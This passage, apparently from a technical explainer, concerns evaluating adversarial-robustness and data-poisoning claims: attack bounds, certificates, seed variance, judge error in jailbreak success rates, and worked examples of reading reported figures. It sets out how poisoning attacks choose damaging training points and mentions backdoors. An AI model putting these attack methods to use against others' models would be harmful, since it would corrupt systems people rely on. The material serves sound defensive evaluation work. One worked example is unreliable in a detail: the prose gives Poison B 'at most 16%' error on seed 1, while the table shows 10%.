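The auditors first train a reference network on the original CIFAR-10 data. For each training image, they use the formula for linear classifiers to predict how far an attack could lower the margin between the correct class and the most likely wrong one. They select the 1% of images with the lowest predicted margins, relabel each one as that wrong class, and train a new network with the defence. When the new network gives one of these images its false label, as intended, they run 20 steps of PGD to look for a small change to the image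 that brings back the correct label.

The table shows results at a budget of 8/255 for three forms of adversarial training. The ordinary attack success rate is the share of correctly classified test images that an attack made the network get wrong.

| Defence | Robust accuracy under attack | Ordinary attack success | Planted images recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 91.1% |
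| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 64.3% |

The three defences look similar under ordinary attacks but differ widely on the planted images. Jung and Szyller conclude that ordinary evaluation can miss systematic weaknesses. The 91.1% applies to the planted images and should not be read as an error rate for ordinary ones. The auditors chose these images because they expected them to be fragile, and the false labels conflict with what the network learns from similar images. A small change that restores the correct answer may therefore be unusually easy to find. The audited network was also trained on the false labels, so it differs from the one a developer would deploy.

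The recovery rate is a lower bound, since PGD started only once from each planted image and may have missed changes that would have worked. Other planted images might also expose a greater weakness. Jung and Szyller used the trained TRADES network to move the planted images closer to its decision boundary, then retrained it. Over two rounds, recovery rose from 64.3% to 73.8%, and the average change needed fell from 5.28/255 to 4.27/255.

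They also audited two certified defences. With randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for planted ones. PGD never recovered a planted image within its certified radius. We would expect this if the certificates are valid, but a failed search can't confirm that they are.

### Bounds, estimates and indications

These kinds of evidence differ in strength. A bound holds for any network, an estimate depends on assumptions that the attacker usually can't check, and an indication only makes a conclusion more plausible.

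| Evidence | Type | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Damage done by an attack | Bound | The worst-case impact is at least this large |
| Certificate | Bound | The worst-case impact is at most this large |
| Number of independent restarts | Bound, at a stated confidence | Few starting points lead to a higher loss |
| Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formulas | Estimate | The share of starts that lead to unseen maxima, if their prior assumptions suit the network |
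| CLEVER | Estimate | A lower limit on the minimum distortion, if the samples reveal the steepest slope |
| Clustered losses or a flat curve | Indication | More runs of the same search will probably add little |
| Recovered planted images | Bound for those images, indication for others | The defence has weak spots that ordinary tests may miss |

Unlike a certified lower bound, a CLEVER score can exceed the true minimum distortion, so combining it with an attack doesn't give an interval that must contain that minimum. If the score is 0.04 and an attack succeeds with a change of 0.08, the minimum distortion is at most 0.08, but it could still be below 0.04.

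## Attacks on training data

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters some of the training data, and the damage appears only after someone trains a model on that data. Spam filters are a classic target, because anyone who can send email can influence what they learn. The attacker's budget is usually the number or share of training examples they control, sometimes with a limit on how far each one may change. The attacker may want to lower overall accuracy, cause errors on particular inputs, or plant a backdoor, which makes the model misclassify any input containing a certain pattern.

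As with attacks on inputs, the damage an attacker achieves is a lower bound on the worst case. But measuring the damage from a set of poisoned examples takes a full training run, whereas testing an altered image takes one pass through the network.

### One optimisation inside another

Write D for the clean training data, P for the poisoned examples and θ for the model's weights. The attacker's problem is

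worst-case impact = max of loss(θ̂(P), D) over all allowed P

where θ̂(P) is the θ that minimises loss(θ, D and P together)

The defender's training is the inner problem, and the attacker's search is the outer one. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) study a case where the inner problem is easy. The training loss of logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights, is convex and has exactly one minimum, but the outer problem is still nonconvex.

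A model with one weight β illustrates why. It gives an input x a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−βx)) of being positive. Suppose it has ten clean training examples, all with x = 1, eight positive and two negative. Training without a penalty sets β to 1.386, which gives the correct probability of 80%. The attacker adds one example with a negative label and chooses its x between −1 and 1.

| x of the added example | β after training | Loss on the clean data |
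|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.504 | 5.0149 |
| −0.85 | 1.506 | 5.0152 |
| −0.5 | 1.490 | 5.0125 |
| 0 | 1.386 | 5.0040 |
| 0.5 | 1.196 | 5.0342 |
| 1 | 0.981 | 5.1462 |

The clean loss is lowest at β = 1.386, so the attacker can raise it by moving β in either direction. A positive x lowers β and a negative x raises it, so the clean loss has two peaks as a function of x. The left peak is low because the model already assigns a low probability of being positive to an example far to the left, so adding one with a negative label changes β little. Gradient ascent from any negative starting point ends at x = −0.85, which adds 0.011 to the loss, although the attacker could add as much as 0.142 with a positive x.

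In general, a poisoned example's contribution to the training gradient is proportional to its features multiplied by the model's error on it, and that error depends on both the features and the weights. Costa and colleagues rewrote the problem so that its only nonconvex terms are products of two unknowns. A solver can then bound each product and split the ranges of the unknowns, much as a complete verifier splits on neurons.

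### What "worst case" means when training is random

Logistic regression with a penalty always gives the same model for the same data, but a neural network can end at any of many minima, depending on its random starting weights and the random order in which it sees its data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) warn in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that an attack that works with one random seed, the number that fixes these choices, might fail with another. They add that a single poisoned example might trap training in a very bad minimum.

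They raise both as possibilities but tested neither. They did test how well attacks on linear models work when training changes. One of their attacks was designed for a certain penalty on large weights. When the defender used a penalty ten times weaker, the model's error on a spam dataset was less than 10% under that attack and 22% under another.

With random training, "worst case" can mean several things. Suppose there are only two seeds and two possible sets of poisoned examples, with these test errors:

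| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison A | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Poison B | 10% | 24% | 17% |

Suppose a model is trained with one of two equally likely random seeds, and an attacker can make one of two changes to the training data, A or B. A causes 30% error with seed 1 and 10% with seed 2, while B causes at most 16% with seed 1 and 24% with seed 2. An attacker who must choose before training, without knowing the seed, can cause an average error of at most 20%. One who knows the seed can choose A for seed 1 and B for seed 2, for an average of 27%. If the worst case also includes the unluckiest seed, it is 30%. An attacker who tuned A to seed 1 could truthfully report 30% error, but the next training run might give 10%.

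Most real attackers have to plant their data before anyone trains on it, so a suitable measure of worst-case impact is the highest average damage, over training seeds, that any allowed poison can do. A defender who cares more about rare disasters could instead use the highest probability, over allowed poisons, that the error exceeds some limit.

Under either definition, one training run no longer gives a strict lower bound. The attacker has to retrain several times with the same poison and estimate the average. Keeping the best result, which is safe for attacks on a fixed classifier, can now overstate the damage. Suppose each of 20 sets of poison causes 20% error on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. If the attacker trains once on each set, the highest of the 20 errors will average about 23.7%. Retraining with new seeds on the set that scored highest removes this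 bias.

### A certificate with a matching attack

For some convex models, researchers can bound the damage from above and below. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, considered a defender who removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier on the remaining data. They replaced the loss on the clean data with the loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so that the attacker maximises the same quantity the defender minimises. The replacement can only raise the value, because no example has a negative loss.

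If the attacker may choose the poison after seeing the weights, the resulting loss is at least as high as when the attacker chooses first, and the best poison for any fixed weights is many copies of a single point. The algorithm repeatedly finds the point with the highest loss under the current weights, adds it to the attack and adjusts the weights to fit it better. Each set of weights gives an upper bound on the loss the worst attack can cause, and the collected points form an attack that gives a lower bound. With a convex loss and a fixed rule for removing outliers, the two bounds approach each other as the dataset grows.

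Relating this quantity to test error requires assuming that the loss on the clean training data is close to the test loss and that removing outliers from the clean data has little effect on the model.

Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed, unrealistically, that the defender knew the true centre of each class and removed any point too far from it. They added 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones to two datasets, one of images of the digits 1 and 7 and one of photographs of dogs and fish. No attack they tried raised the test error above 4%, and the certified upper bounds on the worst case were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs. A gradient-based attack did less damage than the one their algorithm produced, apparently because it got stuck in local optima.

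The result depends heavily on the data. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% against the same kind of defence. The certificate was also much looser for IMDB, partly because it does not account for the fact that word features must be whole numbers.

The certificates also do not cover a defender who has to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data. The attacker can then move the centres, which lets more extreme points through. With 30% poison, the error rose from about 1% on each dataset to 40% on the digits and 22% on the photographs. The 40% error on the digits is far above the 7% certified for the defender who knew the true centres.

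Koh and colleagues later attacked five defences of this more realistic kind. On the Enron email collection, a linear spam filter had 3% error without poison. The table shows what three attacks achieved with 3% poison against whichever defence worked best.

| Attack | Test error | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the test loss | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
| Choose harmful weights, then find poison that produces them | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
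| Steinhardt and colleagues' method, guided by harmful weights | 23.7% | 28 minutes |

Someone who ran only the first attack would have underestimated the worst case by at least 5.4 points. Without the guidance, the third attack produced only 10% error against a defence that discards high-loss examples.

If training directly minimised the number of errors, 3% poison could add only about 3 points of error on the training data. Koh and colleagues point out that the usual losses have no upper limit, so a few badly fitted examples can outweigh many clean ones. Minimising the number of errors directly is much harder than minimising these losses.

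### Separating weak attacks from loose bounds

Costa and colleagues used their reformulation to look for the exact worst case on eight datasets, with poison equal to 5% to 20% of the clean training data. The labels of the poisoned examples were fixed, and the attacker chose only their features. They first ran a local search from five random starts, then gave a global solver an hour per problem. The table shows four of the datasets at 5% poison. The accuracies are averages over five splits of the data, and the losses are for one of those splits.

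| Dataset | Accuracy lost to the local attack | Highest loss found by the global solver | Upper bound on the loss | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam) | 26.0 points | 913 | 967 | 6% |
| Banknote (forgeries) | 13.2 points | 210 | 249 | 18% |
| College (type of college) | 14.4 points | 102 | 126 | 23% |
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 points | 46 | 74 | 62% |

Across all datasets and budgets, the new formulation left the upper bound between 4.2% and 78.3% above the loss under the best attack found. None of the 128 runs proved that its attack was the best possible, even on a dataset with only 64 training examples and three poisoned ones. The percentages make the bounds look tighter than they would if measured against only the loss added by the poison, because they are measured against the whole loss, including the part the model would have without poison.

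On Spambase, the local attack reached an average loss of about 908 at 5% poison and 998 at 20%. The global solver's best attacks, on a single split, reached 913 and 999. An hour of global search therefore improved little on a local search that took about a minute or less. But the upper bound at 20% was 1,122, so a much stronger attack could still exist. These bounds apply to the loss on the clean training data, so they don't limit how far test accuracy can fall, and they are accurate only up to the solver's numerical tolerances.

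Researchers need the exact worst case to tell whether a weak attack or a loose bound causes such a gap. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) computes it for a problem even simpler than logistic regression. Some databases use a straight line to predict a number's position in a sorted list, and the attacker inserts extra numbers to make the line fit badly.

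The standard attack is greedy. It repeatedly inserts whichever number raises the error most, without reconsidering earlier choices. For the list 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36, 39, the greedy attack inserts 12 and then 10, which raises the mean squared error from 0.13 to 0.56. The best pair is 37 and 38, which raises it to 0.60. The greedy attack never finds this pair because neither 37 nor 38 is the best single number to insert.

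Sato and colleagues proved that in an optimal attack, every inserted number is either next to an original number or connected to one by a chain of other inserted numbers. This left few enough possible attacks to check them all for lists of 50 numbers with up to five insertions. Across 3,000 cases, the greedy attack always achieved at least 93.3% of the true worst case, and their upper bound was never more than 9.2% too high.

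They also traced the upper bound's inaccuracy to two assumptions, that the attacker can insert duplicates and that the attacker can respond to the slope of the line. The second assumption resembles the step in Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate. It added more error on most lists, but duplicates added more when the list had few unused numbers. For lists of 1,000 numbers, where they could not compute the exact answer, the bound was on average 3% above the greedy result and never more than 25% above it.

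### Carrying bounds through training

Steinhardt and colleagues' upper bound fails for neural networks because an attacker could steer training into a bad local minimum. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by following the training procedure and keeping a range for each weight that must contain its value whatever the attacker does.

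Each range starts as a single number, the weight's initial value. For each batch of training data, the method uses bound propagation to bound every example's gradient over all weights in the current ranges. It then assumes the attacker has altered the examples in the batch that can change the gradient most, up to the budget. The method combines these bounds to find the largest and smallest possible update to each weight, which give its next range. After the last batch, the method checks whether a prediction stays the same for every combination of weights in the final ranges.

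The ranges can grow much faster than the attacker's real influence. Suppose a model has one weight, and each training step moves it a tenth of the way towards the average label in a batch of ten. The attacker can shift one label per batch by up to 1 in either direction.

| Training steps | True width of the range | Width from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 23 |
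| 100 | 0.20 | 2,756 |

Each step shrinks earlier differences in a weight by 10%, because a higher weight is pulled down harder. Interval arithmetic treats the weight and the pull on it as unrelated, so it widens the weight's range by 10% instead. The method also picks the worst examples separately for each weight, although no single attack could be the worst for all of them.

Useful certificates therefore often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The bounds also loosen with deeper networks and with more than two classes. Sosnin and colleagues took a small network that separated normal from abnormal retinal scans and retrained only its later layers to recognise a new disease. Each batch had 6,000 scans, 3,000 of them from the new and possibly poisoned class. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch (10%)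 could be wrong. They also obtained bounds for a network that predicts steering angles, again by retraining only its later layers.

On MNIST with wrong labels, the method never beat an older defence that splits the training data among 3,000 models and takes a vote. One wrong label can affect only one of those models, so it can reduce the winning class's lead by at most two votes. If that lead is 600 votes, 299 wrong labels can't change the result. As with randomised smoothing, this guarantee covers only the vote. Sosnin and colleagues' certificate covers an ordinary model and usually takes less than twice the normal training time, but it holds only for one set of initial weights and one order of the data, so a different seed needs a new certificate.

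*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends this framework to differential privacy and to unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) give an exact method in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. It puts the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test into one optimisation problem. Solving that problem gives the worst attack and a proof that no other does more damage, but so far they have done this only for small models.

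### Reading "1% poison cost 2 points"

Suppose a paper reports that poisoning 1% of the training data lowered a neural network's accuracy by 2 points. If the figure comes from one clean and one poisoned training run, much of the difference could be due to the random seeds. If it comes from five runs on each dataset, and accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for the loss of accuracy would be about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

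The lower end of the range supports the worst-case claim that poisoning 1% of the training data can lower accuracy by at least about half a point on average. The upper end bounds only this attack's effect. Another attack with the same budget could lower accuracy by 10 points, and only a certificate could rule that out.

The claim also depends on what the "1%" is a percentage of. Steinhardt and colleagues count poison relative to the clean data, so their 30% is about 23% of the final training set. Sosnin and colleagues count poisoned examples per batch, which allows an attacker to alter different examples in every batch. Damage at one percentage also doesn't predict damage at another. In Costa and colleagues' tests, raising the poison from 5% to 20% increased the loss of accuracy on Banknote from 13 to 29 points but left it at about 26 points on Spambase.

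Poisoned training data can be harmful even when it lowers average accuracy only slightly. Koh and colleagues note that about 50 poisoned examples can cause an error on one chosen input, and a backdoor can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged.

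## Reading a reported result, step by step

How much a robustness figure tells you depends on what the attacker could change, which inputs the testers used, and what baseline they measured the damage from. It also depends on how strong the search was, whether it suited the model, whether the testers combined their attacks input by input, and whether they also give an upper bound on the worst-case damage. An invented paper illustrates these checks in order. It reports the following accuracies for one image classifier, all on the same 1,000 test images and with a budget of 8/255 per pixel.

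| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 90% |
| Attack A | 62% |
| Attack B | 60% |
| A and B combined | 57% |
| Certified | 41% |

### What the attacker could change, and on which images

A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a robustness claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, no test can refute "robust to small changes" until someone specifies how small the changes must be and how their size is measured.

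The attacker's goal matters because not every error counts. The developer of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. The usual rule in security about the attacker's knowledge is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a secret, as cryptographers keep keys, but Carlini and colleagues require that it be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh random noise for every input qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output doesn't, because an attacker can compare the output with what it should have been and subtract the difference.

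To refute a defence's claim, an attack must also stay within the defence's threat model. If a defence is claimed to resist changes of up to 1.5 in straight-line distance, an attack under the per-pixel measure may reveal a weakness worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute the claim. Tramèr and colleagues followed this rule in *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020), testing each of the thirteen defences they broke under its own threat model.

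A reader also shouldn't assume that a model that passes under a simple budget will withstand other kinds of change, though Carlini and colleagues think one that fails will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

The certified 41% consists of proofs about 410 particular photographs, and these proofs don't cover any photograph outside the test set. The percentage also doesn't show how easily each image can be attacked. Jung and Szyller note that a robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255 gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. In the invented paper, an image that fails after a change of one brightness level counts the same as one that fails only at eight.

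### What baseline the damage starts from

The classifier gets 100 of the 1,000 images wrong before any attack. The combined attacks leave 570 right, so they broke 330 of the 900 it initially got right. A paper could correctly describe this as an error rate of 43%, an added error of 33 points or an attack success rate of 37%. The last two figures count only the damage from the attacks, and the success rate is higher because it usually leaves out the images that were already wrong.

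Some papers count an attack as successful whenever the answer changes, even if the original answer was wrong. If the attacks also changed the answer on 80 of the 100 misclassified images, this rule would give 410 successes out of 1,000, or 41%, although only 330 of them turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

The accuracy on unaltered images also shows how much a defence reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Carlini and colleagues note that if attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm, any such loss may be too much. Some defences reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them, so a reader also needs to know how many ordinary inputs they reject.

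### How hard the attacks searched

The paper should give the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts and how the testers chose them. Carlini, in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, suggests 1,000 steps as a safe starting point, because an attacker who can compute 10 or 100 steps can almost always compute 1,000.

Ten attacks aren't necessarily better than two. The basic iterative method, for example, is an older attack that differs from PGD only in lacking a random start, so running both adds little. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different attacks, each tuned to the defence, to a long table of standard ones. They also warn against testing only with the attack that the developers used in training, since the model may have learned to resist only that attack.

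A failed attack is more informative when the testers have shown that the same code can succeed on an easier target. This could be a similar model without the defence, a defence that others have already broken, or, if the defence uses randomness, the same model with the random choices fixed. If the attack fails in these easier cases, it probably contains a mistake. Even if it succeeds, it may be the wrong attack for the defended model, so the paper should also explain why the defence might have interfered with the search and what the testers did about it.

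A few claims are obviously wrong. For example, Carlini and colleagues point out that the median straight-line distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with a different label is below 9. A paper that reports a median minimum distortion above 9 on MNIST must therefore contain an error, because swapping in the other image would be a smaller change.

Other researchers can look for less obvious errors if the developers release their code and the exact model they tested. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences from ICLR 2018 as evaluating them. Tramèr and colleagues released the code for all their attacks so others could repeat and extend the tests.

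Carlini and colleagues put most of this advice into a checklist, which they call "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy every item, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training is one of the strongest defences even though it did not. I would give more weight to a single attack built around the defence's likely weak point than to a completed checklist.

### Combining the attacks and adding the certificate

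Attack A broke 280 images and attack B broke 300. Together they broke 330, so both succeeded on 250, A alone on 30 and B alone on 50. If the paper had reported only the separate accuracies of 62% and 60%, a reader could have concluded only that robust accuracy is at most 60%. Accuracy against the two attacks combined could have been anywhere from 60% down to 32%, the figure if they had broken no images in common.

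The certificate settles another 410 images.

| Group | Images | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 410 | yes |
| Neither certified nor broken | 160 | unknown |
| Right at first, broken by an attack | 330 | no |
| Wrong before any attack | 100 | no |

Robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 41% and 57%, and the added error is between 33 and 49 points. The undecided 16% could all be robust or all be vulnerable. The figures give no reason to think that half of them are vulnerable rather than a tenth, so the midpoint, 49%, is not an estimate of robust accuracy.

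A reader can also check the two bounds against each other, because certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under attack on the same model, images and budget. If an attack breaks a certified image, the proof is invalid, the attack went over the budget or the two tests used different models. The reader has to compare the results image by image, because the totals can look consistent even if an attack broke a few certified images.

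### Sampling error

The interval from 41% to 57% describes these 1,000 images, but most readers want to know about other images of the same kind. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a clinical trial. Survival among the trial's patients is a description, while a statement about future patients is an inference and needs an allowance for chance.

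For a share p measured on n randomly chosen images, the usual 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With n = 1,000, the margin of error is about 3 points for both 57% and 41%, so a reader can be about 95% confident that robust accuracy on images of this kind lies between 38% and 60%. The chance of error is about 2.5% at each end, or at most about 5% in total.

Testing 10,000 images would shrink each margin to about 1 point but leave the 16 points between the attack and the certificate roughly unchanged. The small margin that many papers print next to the accuracy under attack covers only the uncertainty from the choice of images, so it understates the uncertainty in robust accuracy. It is also valid only if the developers didn't use the same images to pick the best of several models, because doing so would make the chosen model look better than it is.

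### Comparing two models

Suppose a rival model, tested on the same images at the same budget, has 52% accuracy under attack and 46% certified accuracy.

```
Robust accuracy   40        45        50        55        60
First model         |-------------------------------|
Rival                         |-----------|
```

The first model is ahead by 5 points under attack but behind by 5 points in certified accuracy. Its true lead could be anywhere from 41 − 52 = −11 points to 57 − 46 = 11 points, so these figures don't show which model is more robust. If the rival's figures stayed the same, proving that the first model is more robust would require certifying at least 111 of its 160 undecided images, and proving that it is less robust would require successfully attacking at least 111 of them.

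Real comparisons look much the same. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Melis and colleagues at 2/255, the CC-DIST network could be anywhere from 8.6 points less robust to 4.8 points more robust than the AD-CERT network.

We can prove that one model is more robust than another only if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack. The ranking holds only for the budget tested, since rankings can change with ε. Comparing two models at different budgets is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, a mistake that Chouldechova and colleagues describe.

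### "Our defence adds 10 points"

Suppose the invented paper also tested an older version of the model, without the new defence, and found 47% accuracy under the same attacks. The developers announce that the defence adds 10 points of robustness.

Both 57% and 47% are upper bounds. If the attacks overestimate robust accuracy by g₁ points on the new model and g₂ points on the old one, then

true gain = (57 − g₁) − (47 − g₂) = 10 − g₁ + g₂

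If the attacks miss 14 points of error on the new model and 1 point on the old one, a reported gain of 10 points in robustness is actually a loss of 3. Using the same attacks on both models doesn't remove the problem, because an attack can miss much more error on one model than on another. It often misses more on the new model, since researchers have had less time to adapt attacks to it and the defence may mask its gradients. For example, weight noise seemed to improve robustness by up to ten points until Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradients.

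Proving a gain in worst-case accuracy requires a lower bound for the new model that exceeds an upper bound for the old one. Here the difference is 41 − 47 = −6, so the defence could have lowered worst-case accuracy by up to 6 points. If a stronger attack cut the old model's accuracy to 30%, that would prove a gain of at least 11 points on these images.

Carlini and colleagues ask for the same care with other people's defences. If a defence's accuracy was first reported as 99% and a later attack lowered it to 80%, new papers should use 80% for comparison. Even without a certificate, the developers of the invented defence can say that their attacks left the new model 10 points more accurate than the old one.

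### When the reported damage is too high

So far the attack's successes have all been genuine, so the damage is a lower bound. But several mistakes can push the reported damage above the true worst case.

The simplest error is a change that exceeds the budget. Software often rescales pixel values before they reach the network. If it divides them by 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the original values becomes 32/255 in the rescaled ones. An attacker who mistakenly applies 32/255 to the original image uses four times the budget. Anyone with the altered images can catch this by subtracting the originals and checking the largest difference. If 40 of the 330 broken images exceeded the limit, the other 290 would still count, and accuracy under attack would be 61% instead of 57%.

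An attack can also change what a picture shows while staying within the budget. The budget is meant to prevent this, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that a budget of 8/255 is not always small enough for the tiny images in CIFAR-10. They trained a model that kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack and showed people attacked images that had fooled it. From this small study they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels, and that people would classify only about 90% correctly.

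If that estimate is right, a good part of the model's 26% error may come from images that a person would also call something else. The 26% is still a valid lower bound on how often an allowed change can move the answer away from the original label, but not on how often the model is wrong about the picture. The problem probably grows as models improve, because attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. A perfect score on this test would then require a model to label a picture "horse" even when it no longer looks like one.

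For an image with a known label, a program can check whether the classifier erred. Other systems need a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded, and the judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues study attacks that try to get harmful answers from language models, where the judge is often another model. If the true success rate is α, the reported rate is on average

(share of real successes that the judge accepts) × α + (share of failures that it accepts) × (1 − α)

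In their example, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The reported rates are 60% and 46% because the judge accepts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second. On the first system, an attack that never worked would still have a reported success rate of 30%. If the testers measure the judge's error rates separately for each system, they can solve the formula for the true rate α and get 50% in both cases.

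A randomised model can classify the same input correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that if a classifier is right with probability p on each try, it is right on all of N independent tries with probability pᴺ. A model that errs on 2% of tries therefore has a 64% chance of erring at least once in 50. The 64% figure is appropriate for an attacker who can keep resubmitting the same file, but the error rate on a single try is still 2%.

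Lucas and colleagues showed that an attacker can lower the accuracy of randomised smoothing by repeating the same input, even with 100 noisy copies per vote. Accuracy eventually falls below that of a version that uses the same noise every time. That version isn't affected, because repeating an input always gives the same answer.

Mixing the two ways of counting can determine which attack looks stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported 89% success for its own attack on a language model and 31% for an earlier one. The paper scored its own attack on the best of 392 responses to each request, but the earlier one on a single response. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives at least one success 98% of the time.

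### A shortened evaluation

Cutting a search short loosens the bound but leaves it valid. In the 2026 paper *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Kai Wang replaced the last layer of existing robust models with one that compares distances to typical examples of each class. Wang left out the FAB attack, judging it too weak to threaten these models. Because computing resources were limited, Wang also used 40 attack steps instead of AutoAttack's usual 100 and tested only a quarter of the CIFAR images. The resulting accuracies were about 0.5% higher than on the RobustBench leaderboard, which Wang attributes to a few borderline images surviving the shorter attack.

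The evaluation was careful in other ways. The new layer makes the model's output change abruptly, which interferes with gradient attacks, so Wang attacked two smoother substitutes and tried the resulting images on the real model. Wang also used Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

Wang argues that the shorter search doesn't affect comparisons, because every model had the same settings. That would follow if the search missed the same share of errors on every model. But the half-point difference comes from comparing scores with the leaderboard, and the modified models had no earlier leaderboard scores, so the same check wasn't possible for them. A model whose output jumps could easily lose more under a longer search than the original did.

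This matters more when the gain is small. The largest reported gain on CIFAR-10 was 5.6 points, and an extra half point of missed errors would hardly change it. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, two of the gains were 0.4 and 0.8 points, so the same half point could erase the smaller one.

Sampling error is also a concern for the smaller gain. A quarter of the test set is 2,500 images, so 0.4 points is a net difference of about 10 images. The new layer may correct some of the old layer's errors and introduce others. A net difference of 10 is statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if the two models' results differ on no more than about 26 images in total, and the paper doesn't report how many differ.

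Bartoldson and colleagues also used a 40-step attack for many of their experiments, and note that it tends to give accuracies about 1% higher than AutoAttack. They reported the AutoAttack figure for their best model. Using a faster attack during development and AutoAttack for the final claim seems to me a sensible way to save computation.

### What may be claimed

Jung and Szyller distinguish claims by what it takes to refute them. One damaging change within the budget refutes a certificate, but not a reported accuracy under attack, which already allows for failures. If a later attack breaks one more of the 570 surviving images, the claim "robust accuracy on these images is 57%" becomes false, but "these attacks left 57% accuracy" is still true.

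The table gives wordings for single images and, in the last row, for the whole test set. A complete verifier might produce the exact figure of 48% for the invented model if it could resolve all 160 undecided images.

| Result | Sound wording | Unsound wording |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | "A change within 8/255 makes the model misclassify this image." | "This is the most damaging change within 8/255." |
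| Failed attack | "Attacks A and B, with the stated settings, found no damaging change to this image." | "The model is robust on this image at 8/255." |
| Certificate | "No change within 8/255 makes the model misclassify this image." | "The model is safe from attack." |
| Failed certificate | "The verifier could not prove this image safe within 1,000 seconds." | "This image is vulnerable." |
| Exact result | "The worst-case error on these 1,000 images at 8/255 is 48%." | "The model's worst-case error is 48%, whatever the images or the budget." |
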